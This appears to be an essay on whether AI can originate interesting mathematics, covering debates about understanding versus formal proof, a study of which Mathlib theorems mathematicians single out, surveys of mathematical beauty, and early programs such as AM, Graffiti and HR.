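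Understanding in this sense is more than knowing a definition. Thurston lists seven ways to think about the derivative, including the slope of a tangent line, the speed of a moving object and the best linear approximation near a point. For the function x² at x = 3, the tangent has slope 6, an object at position t² has speed 6 at time 3, and the function is roughly 9 + 6(x − 3) near 3. Thurston observes that the differences between such ideas begin to disappear when mathematicians translate them into formal definitions. A formal library could therefore define the derivative correctly and still leave out much of what mathematicians know about it.

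Thurston's own career had taught him that theorems can even hinder understanding. As a young man he quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students not to enter it, because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He insists that many good questions remained. He blames his papers, which outsiders found formidable, and a system in which mathematicians also need credit for their own theorems. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he sent notes to about 1,200 people and spent much more time explaining. This is one participant's account of one field, but it suggests that proving correct theorems quickly can leave fewer people who understand a subject.

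Thurston also had a personal stake in the argument. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work as an example when they criticized speculative mathematics, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote his essay often forget this. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that Thurston was describing the kind of understanding a teacher might want to give students, and that he had steered the discussion away from the reliability of the written record. They have a point, since somebody who builds on a theorem needs it to be true, however illuminating it is. But Thurston wanted mathematicians to write clearer proofs, partly because readers find mistakes in them more easily, and he did not want to weaken the standard of proof.

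### Theorems as a proxy

David Bessis, who left academic research to found a machine-learning company, explains in his April 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy* why mathematicians who wanted understanding rewarded theorems. He argues that concepts were always the valuable part of mathematics, but that they are hard to judge, so mathematicians gave jobs and prizes for theorems instead. This worked because people could rarely settle a big conjecture without inventing a better concept on the way. Bessis made his own name by settling a classical conjecture, using a definition from another of his papers. He never submitted that paper to a journal, but he considers the definition the better work.

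AI breaks this connection if it can prove the theorems without the concepts. Benson-Tilsen drew a similar conclusion about what solved problems reveal about a machine's ability. Bessis adds that the solutions may also be worth less. He cites the startup Math Inc, which used AI to produce a formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorems about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. The proof is 200,000 lines of Lean code, with no clear set of definitions that other people could use. Bessis says that such a proof is not "accretive", meaning that mathematicians can't build on it. He expects formal mathematics to split into Mathlib, which people curate, and "Mathslop", a collection of results known to be true through proofs nobody has ever understood.

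Bessis admits that mathematicians who now say their subject is about understanding sound as if they are making an excuse. Thurston's essay is good evidence that they are not, because he wrote it 32 years before AI began to settle famous conjectures. But Bessis also quotes Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds". Many mathematicians seem to have valued understanding in private while competing for theorems in public, so an outsider has some reason to be suspicious.

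Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, agrees that mathematicians used solved problems as a proxy for their other goals, and warns that a proxy stops working when people optimize for it too hard. He separates the work on a problem into five stages:

| Stage | What it involves | What Tao expects of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Generating a proof | Finding an argument | Already much faster, and still accelerating |
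| Verifying it | Checking every step, possibly in Lean | Already much faster, and still accelerating |
| Explaining it | Writing it so that other mathematicians can follow | Mixed results now, with considerable improvement to come |
| Winning acceptance | Other mathematicians absorb the result and use it | Useful as a filter, but no substitute for human referees |
| Making it canonical | Giving the result its natural generality and its best proof, and putting it in textbooks | Less help here than at any other stage |

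Tao calls the work that follows verification *digestion*. He wants mathematicians to give more credit for it, and less for being the first to prove something. In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, Lehalle (2026) makes the compatible proposal that authors state why they chose a problem and which steps of the proof others could strengthen or reuse, because a formal script conveys neither.

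The history of the group concept shows that digesting a result can involve more than tidying it up. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, remarks that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's framework became fundamental. But Jordan's definition of a group came almost forty years after Galois's work. If digesting a result can produce its most useful definition, then people who digest a machine's proof may also be originating concepts, and they would deserve some of the credit for any resulting framework.

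### Whether a proof that nobody understands is a proof

In April 2026 Bessis imagined an AI company proving the Riemann hypothesis in two million lines of Lean, though he did not expect exactly that to happen. In November an Anthropic mathematician used the company's model Claude to produce a far longer proof, which he released and nobody could read through. The next day the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib announced that they had "full confidence" in it, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

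The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), object to the word "proof". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof has to justify belief in a theorem.
2. Proofs are special because they give people reasons that don't depend on anybody's word. In principle, you can go back and check a proof by yourself.
3. People can check an argument, and find each other's mistakes in it, only if they can understand it and share it.

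Conclusion: a proof must be intelligible and shareable.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results that Lean has verified. But he calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he has not convinced himself that they are true.

Under David Hilbert's rival definition, as stated in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026), a proof is a sequence of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom of logic or follows from earlier ones by a single rule: if A and "A implies B" have already appeared, B may come next. A proof in this sense doesn't need readers, so an enormous Lean file that passes the checker qualifies.

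Premise 3 is the weak point in De Toffoli and Duede's argument, because a person can check a proof without understanding it. Somebody who adds up the numbers from 1 to 100 in order has checked every step and trusted nobody, but has not noticed the pairs that explain the answer. Each line of a formal proof is similarly simple, but there are too many lines for a person to check in practice. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians already trust each other about work outside their own fields. Thurston goes further, saying that some accepted results may have no written source. If it is enough that a person could check all of this *in principle*, then the same standard allows formal proofs, since a person with enough time could check those too.

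Their argument does support the weaker conclusion that an unintelligible proof does only part of what people want a proof to do. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) notes that the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement on AI and mathematics, gives proof two purposes, "certainty and understanding". A formal proof that nobody understands can provide certainty. Tao would likewise regard a proof that no human can properly explain as "incomplete", even after formal verification, and would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk about it. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) recommends that a proof ideally have both a human version and a formal one.

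Much of the dispute is therefore about the meaning of a word, since all these writers could agree on what the Lean file does and does not provide. A practical question remains: whether other mathematicians may rely on the theorem. Forbidding them would be odd, because a proof that has passed a sound checker is more reliable than most of what they already cite.

Mathematics can be both formal and intelligible. Filippo Nuccio, a Mathlib maintainer, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026) that people understand mathematics better by formalizing it, and that their understanding is the content of what they produce. Bessis likewise criticized Math Inc because nobody had organized the code so that others could use it.

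### Who decides what matters

Mark Braverman of Princeton treats understanding as one of several possible goals in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, a December 2026 post. Some mathematicians value understanding most, and others value competition, joy, education or applications. Braverman wants each group to make its case and the community to decide how to combine their views. His main claim is that mathematicians have to assign value to mathematics, and may assign it differently once proofs are easy to produce. He compares this to the invention of alchemy, writing that if gold lost its value the same day, nobody would accuse the appraisers of moving the goalposts.

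Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, also give mathematics more than one function. They list four: to discover fundamental truths about the universe, to form part of human culture, to provide tools for applications and to develop people's minds. A machine could discover many of these truths and provide many of these tools without anyone understanding how. Bessis partly agrees. He thinks it would be rational to spend billions on solving the equations of plasma containment if this led to fusion reactors sooner, even if people had to wait a century or two to understand the solution, but he would not say the same about the Riemann hypothesis.

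The comparison with gold holds for how mathematicians are rewarded. If proofs are easy to produce and good explanations are rare, a university can sensibly hire the people who explain. Etingof and Gerovitch want this kind of change, from an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication lists to one that values judgement, vision and communication. They want universities to rely more on talks, discussions and oral examinations, and less on papers alone.

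The comparison does not work for judging what AI can do. Suppose people had agreed in 2020 that only a creative mind could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an AI then proved it. They might give such proofs less credit because they had become easier to produce, but that would not show that the proof needed no creativity. They would have to examine the proof to find out. Klowden and Tao (2026) anticipated this difficulty in March, in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*. They suggested that people could still tell human work from AI work by asking for a coherent explanation and defence of the process behind it, but asked whether the standard would have to change again if an AI passed that test too.

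Braverman also says that a machine "cannot decide what matters to *us*". This is true in the sense that a concept nobody cares about does not matter to anybody, whatever a machine recommends. But people who have the right to decide can still decide badly. The French Academy was entitled to reject Galois's memoir in 1831, but doing so was a mistake, because the memoir answered a question that algebraists had been asking for centuries. If value were simply whatever the community assigned, the rejection would have been correct at the time and would have become wrong only when opinion changed. A machine that pointed out the mistake would still have left the decision to the Academy.

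Braverman's view is close to the social argument about interestingness, but he draws a different lesson from it. If a community chooses its own standard, a critic can call the standard arbitrary, and Braverman can reply that the community is entitled to it. Both may be right, because a standard can be a legitimate guide to what people do with their time even if it is a poor measure of what a machine can do.

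### Whether the position defines the question away

Thurston tentatively suggests that mathematics is the smallest subject that includes whole numbers and geometry and consists of what mathematicians study, where mathematicians are "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics". By this definition no AI could be a mathematician, but that is a weak argument for a limit on AI because it depends only on the word "humans". The definition does not settle whether an AI can originate concepts that advance human understanding.

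A more serious gap is that the appeal to understanding gives no criterion for what is worth understanding. A patient person could come to understand plinth numbers completely. Thurston measures success by whether people think more clearly and effectively about mathematics, but people can think clearly about something dull. Defenders of this position therefore need a criterion from one of its rivals. Braverman would let the community choose. Klainerman believes that mathematical objects exist independently of us and that the deeper goal is to understand them, so the choice depends partly on what exists. On his version, depth could explain why groups deserve more attention than plinth numbers, and the goal of human understanding would explain why it matters that people grasp them.

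### Setting the aim and serving it

Even if people set the aim of mathematics, it doesn't follow that only people can achieve it. A restaurant's customers decide whether they like the food, but this doesn't give them any special ability to cook. If a machine had defined a group in 1830 and explained the definition well, it would have improved algebraists' understanding of equations as much as Galois's work did.

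Several of these writers accept this. Bessis expects that artificial systems will probably surpass people at every kind of mathematical creativity eventually, though not through a simple continuation of current trends. Etingof and Gerovitch allow that AI may become better than people at choosing questions. They call the cultural function of mathematics "irreducibly human", but they mean that people would interpret and communicate mathematics, and might be secondary in discovering anything new. Tao's point about acceptance is similar, since mathematicians cannot absorb a result unless they do some of the work themselves. These are good reasons to think mathematics will continue to need people who understand it, but they don't show that the concepts have to come from people.

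Whether an AI can receive credit for a concept does not affect how much the concept helps mathematicians. The Leiden Declaration reserves credit for humans, while the mathematician Timothy Gowers, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), questions such categorical rules.

People can test whether AI explains mathematics well enough, and the evidence so far is mixed. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry through, or even obscure, the most interesting ones. But he also reports on a trial in which the First Proof project gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Expert referees judged the solutions on correctness and exposition. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. So AI can already write acceptable accounts of some research-level proofs, though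 explaining a whole new framework would be harder.

Some of the difficulty may come from unfamiliarity. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* found that AI proofs tend to build from the foundations where a human would cite an established shortcut, and that they differ from human proofs more often as the statements get more complex. Readers who expect this may find the proofs easier to follow. Tao also worries that a proof can be too polished, so that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Human authors reveal the hard steps with an apology or an unusually careful lemma. An AI could add such warnings deliberately, but it would have to know what people find hard, which may differ from what it found hard.

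Thurston had the same problem. He had learned much of his mathematics alone, and many of his ways of thinking were foreign to his colleagues. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for the analysts, and the reverse was true of other parts. Readers of his notes told him that their seminars had spent three weeks on the details of a single section. He learned to explain his ideas partly from such complaints, and an AI could presumably do the same.

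There may also be concepts that people could not understand however well they were explained. A LessWrong comment on *The fall of the theorem economy* quotes a Ted Chiang story in which "metahumans" do the research and journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant ordinary people. By Thurston's measure, those discoveries would fail as mathematics for humans, although the metahumans were clearly able to make them. The same measure could mislead us about AI. A machine's concept may fail to improve people's understanding because the idea is poor or because the machine has explained a good idea badly, and only a poor idea would be evidence that the machine cannot originate concepts.

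## How far mathematicians agree on what is interesting

Mathematicians' judgement of what is interesting can serve as a test for machines only if mathematicians broadly agree. If each had a different standard, a machine's work might impress one and bore another, and we would learn little about the machine from either reaction.

Mathematicians don't completely agree even about which proofs are valid, so we shouldn't expect them to completely agree about what is interesting. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) describe a survey in which Weber and Czocher asked nearly 100 mathematicians whether five proofs were valid. Almost all accepted two textbook proofs and rejected an argument that relied only on examples. But only 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof, and 39% accepted a purely visual one.

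### What mathematicians single out

One way to study interest is to look at which results mathematicians make prominent in their own work. Gangloff did this in November 2026 with 237,115 theorems from Mathlib, using three signs that somebody thought a theorem stood out:

- *Main results.* Mathlib's contributors often begin a file with a description that lists its main results. They list 3,205 theorems in this way.
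- *Curated lists.* Four lists kept alongside Mathlib link to notable theorems. One is a well-known list of 100 theorems that people use to compare proof checkers, and another covers a standard undergraduate curriculum.
- *Names.* Contributors' comments call 1,684 theorems by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem".

None of these signs measures interest exactly. A curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to teach, and a theorem may be named after whoever found it first. But these distortions affect different signs, so a pattern common to all three probably has some other cause.

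Gangloff then described each theorem by 15 features that anyone can compute once it is proved. They include the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results it depends on, the number of areas of mathematics the proof draws on, and how improbable the statement's wording is according to a language model. Gangloff hid the theorems' names from the language models because a name could reveal that a theorem was famous. A statistical procedure gives each feature a weight, and the weighted sum is the theorem's score.

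The measure of success is *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a theorem somebody singled out scores higher than one that nobody did. Suppose a file has two main results, with scores of 8 and 5, and three other theorems, with scores of 6, 3 and 1. Each main result can be paired with each of the other theorems, which makes six pairs. The main result scores higher in five of them, all except 5 against 6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

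| Information used | Main results | Curated lists | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Longest chain of earlier results only | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Length of proof relative to statement only | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Later use in other proofs only | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |

None of the 15 features alone predicts which theorems people single out as well as all of them together, which makes it hard to define interest by one formula. Adding a theorem's later use to the features changes the AUROC by at most 0.003, so much of what makes people single out a theorem is visible before anyone has used it.

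These scores are well above chance, but they are too low to pick out the main results. Mathlib has about 73 other theorems for each main result, and at an AUROC of 0.78 roughly 16 of them would score higher than a typical main result. The comparison is also fairly easy, because many of the other theorems are small steps towards a bigger one. And people had already chosen to include every theorem in the library, so the results don't show how well the features would separate human mathematics from the endless uninteresting theorems a machine could deduce.

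### One standard or several

Gangloff tested whether the three signs reflect one standard by fitting a single set of weights to all of them and comparing it with weights fitted to each sign separately. For main results, the shared weights reach an AUROC of 0.758 and the separate ones reach 0.783. Guessing gives 0.5, so the shared weights achieve 91% of the separate weights' improvement over guessing. The figure is 99% for curated lists and 98% for names. The shared weights give higher scores to theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, particularly if the proof rests on a deep chain of results from several areas.

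Still, different signs mostly mark different theorems. For any two signs, only 3% to 10% of the theorems with at least one have both. For main results and names the figure is 5%, or about 230 theorems. This means that 14% of named theorems are on a file's list of main results, which is ten times the share for Mathlib as a whole, so the overlap is far from random. Part of the reason the overlap is still small is that the signs have different purposes, since even a file on a minor topic can have a main result.

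Gangloff tested whether mathematicians in different subfields, such as algebra and probability, value different things by giving each subfield its own weights. The predictions became slightly worse, by 0.010 to 0.026. Separate weights for about 30 categories of mathematics also brought no benefit in the same test on 20,144 research papers from 2010 to 2018, where a result counted as interesting if the authors stated it in their introduction. Weights for a single subfield rest on less data, so noise could hide small differences in taste.

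This comparison also cannot show whether mathematicians find work in other subfields interesting, because Gangloff ranked each theorem only against others in its own subfield. Algebraists could find all of probability theory boring without changing the result, provided that they and probabilists preferred the same type of theorem within their own subjects. The finding suggests only that subfields use similar criteria internally.

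Individual mathematicians have stable personal tastes. Gangloff took 500 prolific authors, split each author's papers into two halves, and estimated from each half how the author's weights departed from the average. If these departures were only noise, the two estimates would be unrelated. Their correlation was between 0.15 and 0.27, compared with 0.01 for halves from two different authors and about 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same category. However, taking an author's taste into account raised the AUROC by only 0.008.

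The research papers also show modest agreement between authors and later readers. Authors' choices about which results to put in the introduction and which to call theorems instead of lemmas predict, with an AUROC of 0.625, which results later papers cite. Some of this agreement may exist only because many readers never get past the introduction.

Gangloff next tried the weights from Mathlib on two other libraries of formal proofs, Metamath and HOL Light, which have different communities and logical foundations. Five of the features were available in all three libraries.

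| Theorems singled out | Weights from Mathlib | The library's own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath, list of 100 theorems | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| Metamath, named after a person | 0.672 | 0.654 |
| Metamath, other names | 0.416 | 0.583 |
| HOL Light, list of 100 theorems | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| HOL Light, named after a person | 0.749 | 0.715 |
| HOL Light, other names | 0.536 | 0.741 |

The weights transfer well in some rows, but this is weaker evidence of agreement between communities than it looks, because every library uses the same list of 100 theorems, and names such as "Sylow's theorems" are used throughout mathematics. The transfer in these rows mainly shows that famous theorems have similar features however people formalize them.

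Most of the "other names" in Metamath belong to elementary laws, such as the commutative law, and the weights from Mathlib do worse than guessing on these names. Elementary laws matter because so much else depends on them, not because they have long proofs. The shared weights therefore seem to describe what makes a theorem a substantial achievement, which is only one way mathematics can be important.

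### Definitions and close variants

The dispute over AI is mainly about concepts, and the features work much less well for these than for theorems. Mathlib's contributors list 2,735 of its 43,306 definitions as main definitions. Features computable when a definition is written predict this choice with an AUROC of only 0.609. Later use predicts it better, at 0.677, although it added nothing for theorems. Weights learned from theorems reach 0.522 on definitions, barely better than guessing.

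Gangloff also tested whether the form of a definition could predict its future use. The task was to pick out, from 7,577 definitions that existed on 1 July 2024, the 10% that were most used in a 2026 version of Mathlib. Form did not improve the predictions once they took into account how much people were already using each definition in 2024.

This is less surprising given that the features do not include what people can prove with a definition. For example, dropping the law (ab)c = a(bc) barely changes how the definition of a group looks, but Lagrange's theorem fails without that law.

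These results do not prove that nobody can judge a new definition. Gangloff designed most of the features with theorems in mind, and other features might do better. Mathematicians might also do better, since they can often guess what a definition would be good for, but Gangloff did not ask them to judge new definitions that nobody had used. Even later use is an imperfect guide, because contributors may use a definition more after somebody has made it the centre of a file. Gangloff suggests that a machine should keep a new definition provisionally, try to prove things with it, and judge it by the results. People assessing a machine's concepts could do the same, but it would take longer than judging the definitions by reading them.

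The features also do poorly at distinguishing theorems that differ only slightly. For 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, Gangloff had a language model write duller variants, such as special cases, generalizations and weaker versions. For instance, "there are more than a thousand primes" is a weaker version of "there are infinitely many primes". An automated prover confirmed the variants, so the choice between a theorem and its variants did not depend on which statements were true.

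With trivial rewordings removed, the features ranked the original first in 62% of the groups, compared with 26% for random choice. But most of this success came from the text before the theorem in its file, which somebody had written to lead up to that theorem. Without this text, and with the trivial rewordings back in, the features ranked the original first in 33% of the groups, compared with 21% for random choice.

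Even that small advantage seems to have come from patterns in how the language model wrote the variants. When Gangloff left special cases out of the fitting and removed features that directly revealed how a variant was built, the resulting weights ranked the original above a special case in only 16% of pairs. So the features can help find an important theorem, but not identify which version of it mathematicians would keep.

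### Judgements of beauty

What people list or name is indirect evidence, so other researchers have asked them for their opinions, mostly about beauty. Beauty is not the same as interest, since someone could find Ramanujan's formula for π interesting but ugly. But many mathematicians use beauty as a guide to what is worth pursuing, so if they could not agree about beauty, that would weaken the case for a shared standard.

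An early survey, *Are these the most beautiful?* (Wells, 1990), gave mixed results. In it, 68 readers of *The Mathematical Intelligencer* scored 24 theorems for beauty from 0 to 10. *The top 10 most beautiful theorems* reports that Euler's equation came first, followed by Euler's formula relating the corners, edges and faces of a polyhedron, and then Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. The four colour theorem, one of Zeilberger's favourites, came ninth. Some theorems got low scores because they had no simple proof, and others because they seemed too simple. Wells wondered whether readers really found the famous theorems beautiful or were influenced by others' opinions.

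A later experiment found much more disagreement. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, showed 112 mathematicians one proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem. The theorem says that if a finite set of points does not lie on a single line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof is short:

1. Consider every line through at least two of the points, and every point that is not on that line. Choose the point P and the line L that are closest together.
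2. Suppose L contains three or more of the points. Let Q be the place on L nearest to P. Then two of the points on L are on the same side of Q, though one of them may be at Q itself.
3. Draw a line from P to the one farther from Q. The nearer one is closer to this new line than P is to L.
4. This contradicts the choice of P and L, so L contains exactly two of the points.

The proof comes from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection inspired by Paul Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of perfect proofs. The editors call the proof "simply the best". The participants rated how well 20 adjectives described it. On an aesthetics scale made up of four of those adjectives, 60.4% rated the proof below the midpoint and 31.5% rated it above. They also disagreed about how intricate, precise and useful it was. Neither their field nor their career stage explained the differences.

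The four aesthetic adjectives were "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking". A mathematician could find this proof beautiful for its simplicity and still not call it profound, so the low ratings may partly reflect the choice of words. The mathematicians also rated only one proof. Still, Inglis and Aberdein are right that an editor who calls a proof the best cannot assume that other mathematicians agree.

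Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2023), in *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?*, suspected that the rating scale was exaggerating disagreement. Two teachers may rank the same essays in the same order even if one gives much lower marks. So Sa and colleagues showed people two equations at a time and asked which was more beautiful. Twenty-four British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British undergraduates each made 20 choices, and a statistical model turned each group's choices into scores for 20 equations.

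The British and Chinese mathematicians' scores correlated at 0.846, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The British mathematicians' scores correlated with the undergraduates' at 0.781. Both groups of mathematicians put Euler's equation first and the same identity from geometry last. They disagreed more about some equations, such as the rule that eˣ is its own rate of change, which the British mathematicians ranked fifth and the Chinese sixteenth. In a second study, 31 British mathematicians compared eight proofs, and the scores from different halves of the group correlated at 0.643 on average. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) used the same method to ask 38 mathematicians which proofs of a single proposition explained it best, and found "an extremely high level of agreement".

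Differences in strictness probably explain only part of the earlier disagreement. Inglis and Aberdein's participants fell into three groups. One group of 36 gave the proof low ratings on every scale, as strict markers might. But another group of 25 rated it as useful while giving it low ratings for precision and aesthetics, which looks like a difference of opinion about the proof itself. Sa's doctoral thesis concludes that mathematicians generally agree about which objects are beautiful but seem to disagree about what makes them beautiful.

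The high correlations also describe groups, and individuals may agree much less. In *Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty*, Johnson and Steinerberger (2019) asked 300 people recruited online, most of them not mathematicians, to read four short arguments, including Gauss's trick for adding the numbers from 1 to 100, and rate how similar each one was to four landscape paintings. The typical correlation between one person's ranking and the average for everybody else was only 0.22. Averaging this weak shared tendency over hundreds of people still gave very stable results, with a reliability of 0.93 out of 1.

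In a second study, with 299 people and piano music instead of paintings, the typical correlation fell to 0.09, still more than chance would produce. In a third, another 300 people rated the arguments and paintings for beauty and nine other qualities. Elegance, profundity and clarity best predicted the beauty ratings for both. Inglis told Scientific American he found the results "quite counterintuitive, albeit very persuasive", because his own work had led him to expect unstable judgements.

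Training seems to change these judgements. People who had studied university mathematics beyond calculus judged the beauty of the arguments by their profundity, clarity and elegance, while the others relied almost entirely on elegance. The two groups used almost the same criteria for the beauty of paintings. In the first study, eight professional mathematicians also matched the arguments to paintings, and their choices were only weakly related to the laypeople's, though eight is too few to conclude much.

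These studies make it hard to believe that mathematical taste is purely personal. They also suggest that people agree most when the differences are large. Euler's equation, for example, is far more popular than an obscure identity with five indices. People may agree much less when comparing a machine's new concept with a competent but forgettable human one.

### Agreement and objectivity

Even perfect agreement among mathematicians would not show that their interest tracks real features of mathematics. Steinerberger described part of the problem to Yale Alumni Magazine (*The results are beautiful*), asking whether people see mathematical structures as beautiful because of a "human sense of aesthetics" or because they have been "socialized as a mathematician". Mathematicians might therefore agree for at least three reasons: the mathematics really has the quality they see in it, they learned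 the same preferences, or they have the same kind of brain.

An experiment by Inglis and Aberdein gives direct evidence that learned preferences matter. They repeated their earlier experiment with 203 mathematicians, but told half of them that the proof came from *Proofs from the Book*. According to Sa and colleagues, pure mathematicians who were told this rated the proof more highly than those who weren't, while applied mathematicians showed no such effect. *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, the 2020 paper on this experiment, concludes that mathematicians' aesthetic judgements tend to conform to those of others. Gangloff found something similar in a language model that rated the significance of theorems. Given the proofs, the model did about as well as the 15 features on main results and names, and better on curated lists. Gangloff attributes this to the model having learned the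 canon, the results that people teach and survey, which is knowledge about mathematicians more than about the theorems.

Comparing countries gives only limited evidence about whether mathematicians agree because of shared culture or familiarity. Sa and colleagues doubt that their British and Chinese participants simply share one culture, because teaching methods differ and some prominent Chinese mathematicians have tried to preserve a distinct national style. But students in both countries learn many of the same theorems in the same notation, and Euler's equation is famous in both. Sa and colleagues did not measure how familiar participants were with each equation, and they accept that people may like equations because they have seen them often.

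Laypeople have had less of this training, so any agreement among them is harder to attribute to professional habits. It could still come from biology. Johnson and Steinerberger favour an evolutionary explanation, in which people enjoy things that help them make sense of their surroundings. Nearly everyone agrees that sugar tastes sweet, but cats can't taste sweetness. A survey of people alone would not reveal that this agreement depends on human biology.

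Gangloff approaches the problem by repeatedly widening the group of judges. Agreement that comes from a shared culture should break down among people outside that culture, while agreement about something objective should not. Gangloff therefore calls a standard "more objective" the further it extends, but does not claim to have shown that any standard is objective, since all the human judges were people doing mathematics today. Language models are not really outside this group, because they learned from human texts. Their judgements of which problems are interesting also don't reliably match people's, according to work by Mishra and colleagues that Gangloff cites.

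Disagreement would not settle the matter either. Inglis and Aberdein point out that mathematicians could disagree about something that has a correct answer, or could all be wrong in the same way. They find this implausible for beauty, because it is hard to see how a proof could lack beauty if most mathematicians consider it beautiful. It is much more plausible for the usefulness of a concept. For example, most mathematicians of the 1830s wrongly saw no use for groups.

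The three explanations can also be true at once. People who learned the times tables agree that 7 × 8 = 56 because a teacher told them so, and the teacher was right. Similarly, mathematicians may admire groups because their lecturers did, and the lecturers may have had good reasons. We can't tell whether such reasons exist by counting how many people agree, so we have to look at what the concept does.

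## Attempts to make machines recognise and produce interesting mathematics

Mathematicians agree well enough about theorems to give a machine a standard to aim at, and it could try to meet that standard in three ways. *Recognising interest* means telling good mathematics from dull when someone else has written both. *Posing a good problem* means stating a question that mathematicians want answered, perhaps using only terms they already use. *Originating a concept* means introducing a concept without being given its definition. A reader in 1870 who saw that Jordan's definition of a group would be important was recognising interest. The algebraists who asked for a formula for solving equations in x⁵ posed a good problem without having the concept of a group.

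A machine could have one of these abilities and lack the others. People also have to supply the concepts each system starts from, decide how it scores its ideas, and pick out the results worth reporting. The more of this they do, the more the results may reflect their taste instead of the machine's.

### AM and its critics

The first well-known program for inventing mathematical concepts was AM, which Douglas Lenat described in his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford. Lenat gave it about a hundred concepts from set theory, such as lists and equality, and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM used some heuristics to create new concepts and others to estimate how interesting a concept was. It kept a list of possible tasks, each with a score, and always did the highest-scoring task next.

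For example, once AM had defined the divisors of a number, one of its heuristics was to look at extreme cases. This led it to the primes, which have exactly two divisors, and to numbers such as 12, which has six, more than any smaller number. Ramanujan had studied the latter in 1915, though Lenat apparently didn't know that. AM also conjectured from examples that every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way, and it arrived at Goldbach's conjecture. Then it stopped producing good ideas, because its heuristics suited sets and general operations and it could not write new ones for number theory.

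In a 1984 critique, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's written account of AM did not match the program closely enough for anyone to tell what had produced its discoveries. One of their doubts concerned AM's discovery of the whole numbers, which it reached by studying lists of the same length. A crucial step replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, so that (a, b, c) became (T, T, T), which can stand for the number 3. This is a good way to define numbers, but a rule that specialised may already contain most of the discovery.

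Lenat and John Seely Brown gave their own explanation the same year in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, which traced much of AM's success to Lisp, the programming language Lenat had used to write its concepts. AM often made a new concept by slightly changing the code for an old one. In Lisp, a test for whether two lists are equal compares their first items and then applies the same test to the rest. If you delete the comparison of first items, the code tests whether the lists have the same length. Small changes to short Lisp programs often produce something mathematically meaningful. Lenat then tried the method on heuristics, with a program called EURISKO. The changes almost always produced useless rules until he designed a language better suited to heuristics.

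Lenat and Brown also attributed some of AM's success to the human reader. A reader who sees "numbers with exactly two divisors" in a printout recognises the primes and knows why they matter, but AM had only a definition, some examples and a score for them.

Their explanation applies to any system that rediscovers known mathematics. If good concepts are common near the starting point, a program can find them even if it is not very good at judging what is interesting. Some of the insight is then already in the starting language, which people usually choose knowing what they hope to find.

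### Graffiti and HR

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, which dates from the mid-1980s, generated conjectures but not new concepts. Fajtlowicz supplied a collection of graphs, which are networks of points with lines between some of them, and a list of quantities that graph theorists already studied. Graffiti looked for inequalities between these quantities. One of its conjectures was that in any graph where every point can be reached from every other, the average distance between two points is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no line between any two of them. In a path of three points, for instance, the distances are 1, 1 and 2, so the average is 4/3, while the largest such set consists of the two end points and has size 2. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

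Graffiti threw out any inequality that failed for one of its stored graphs. Fajtlowicz later added a filter that kept an inequality only if it gave a sharper bound than all the earlier ones for at least one stored graph. With these simple filters, the program produced conjectures that led graph theorists to write dozens of papers. Decades before language models, machines could therefore pose problems that experts wanted to solve, provided that the experts had supplied the mathematical concepts.

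HR, a program that Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh developed in the late 1990s and named after Hardy and Ramanujan, wrote new definitions. It started from a few basic concepts and applied general rules to them, such as counting the objects that satisfy a condition. One result was the *refactorable numbers*, which are divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 12 is refactorable because it has six divisors and is divisible by 6. Nobody had given HR this definition, and Colton could not find the numbers in the standard encyclopedia of integer sequences. It later turned out that two mathematicians had defined them in 1990, so in Boden's terms the concept was new to HR but not to the world.

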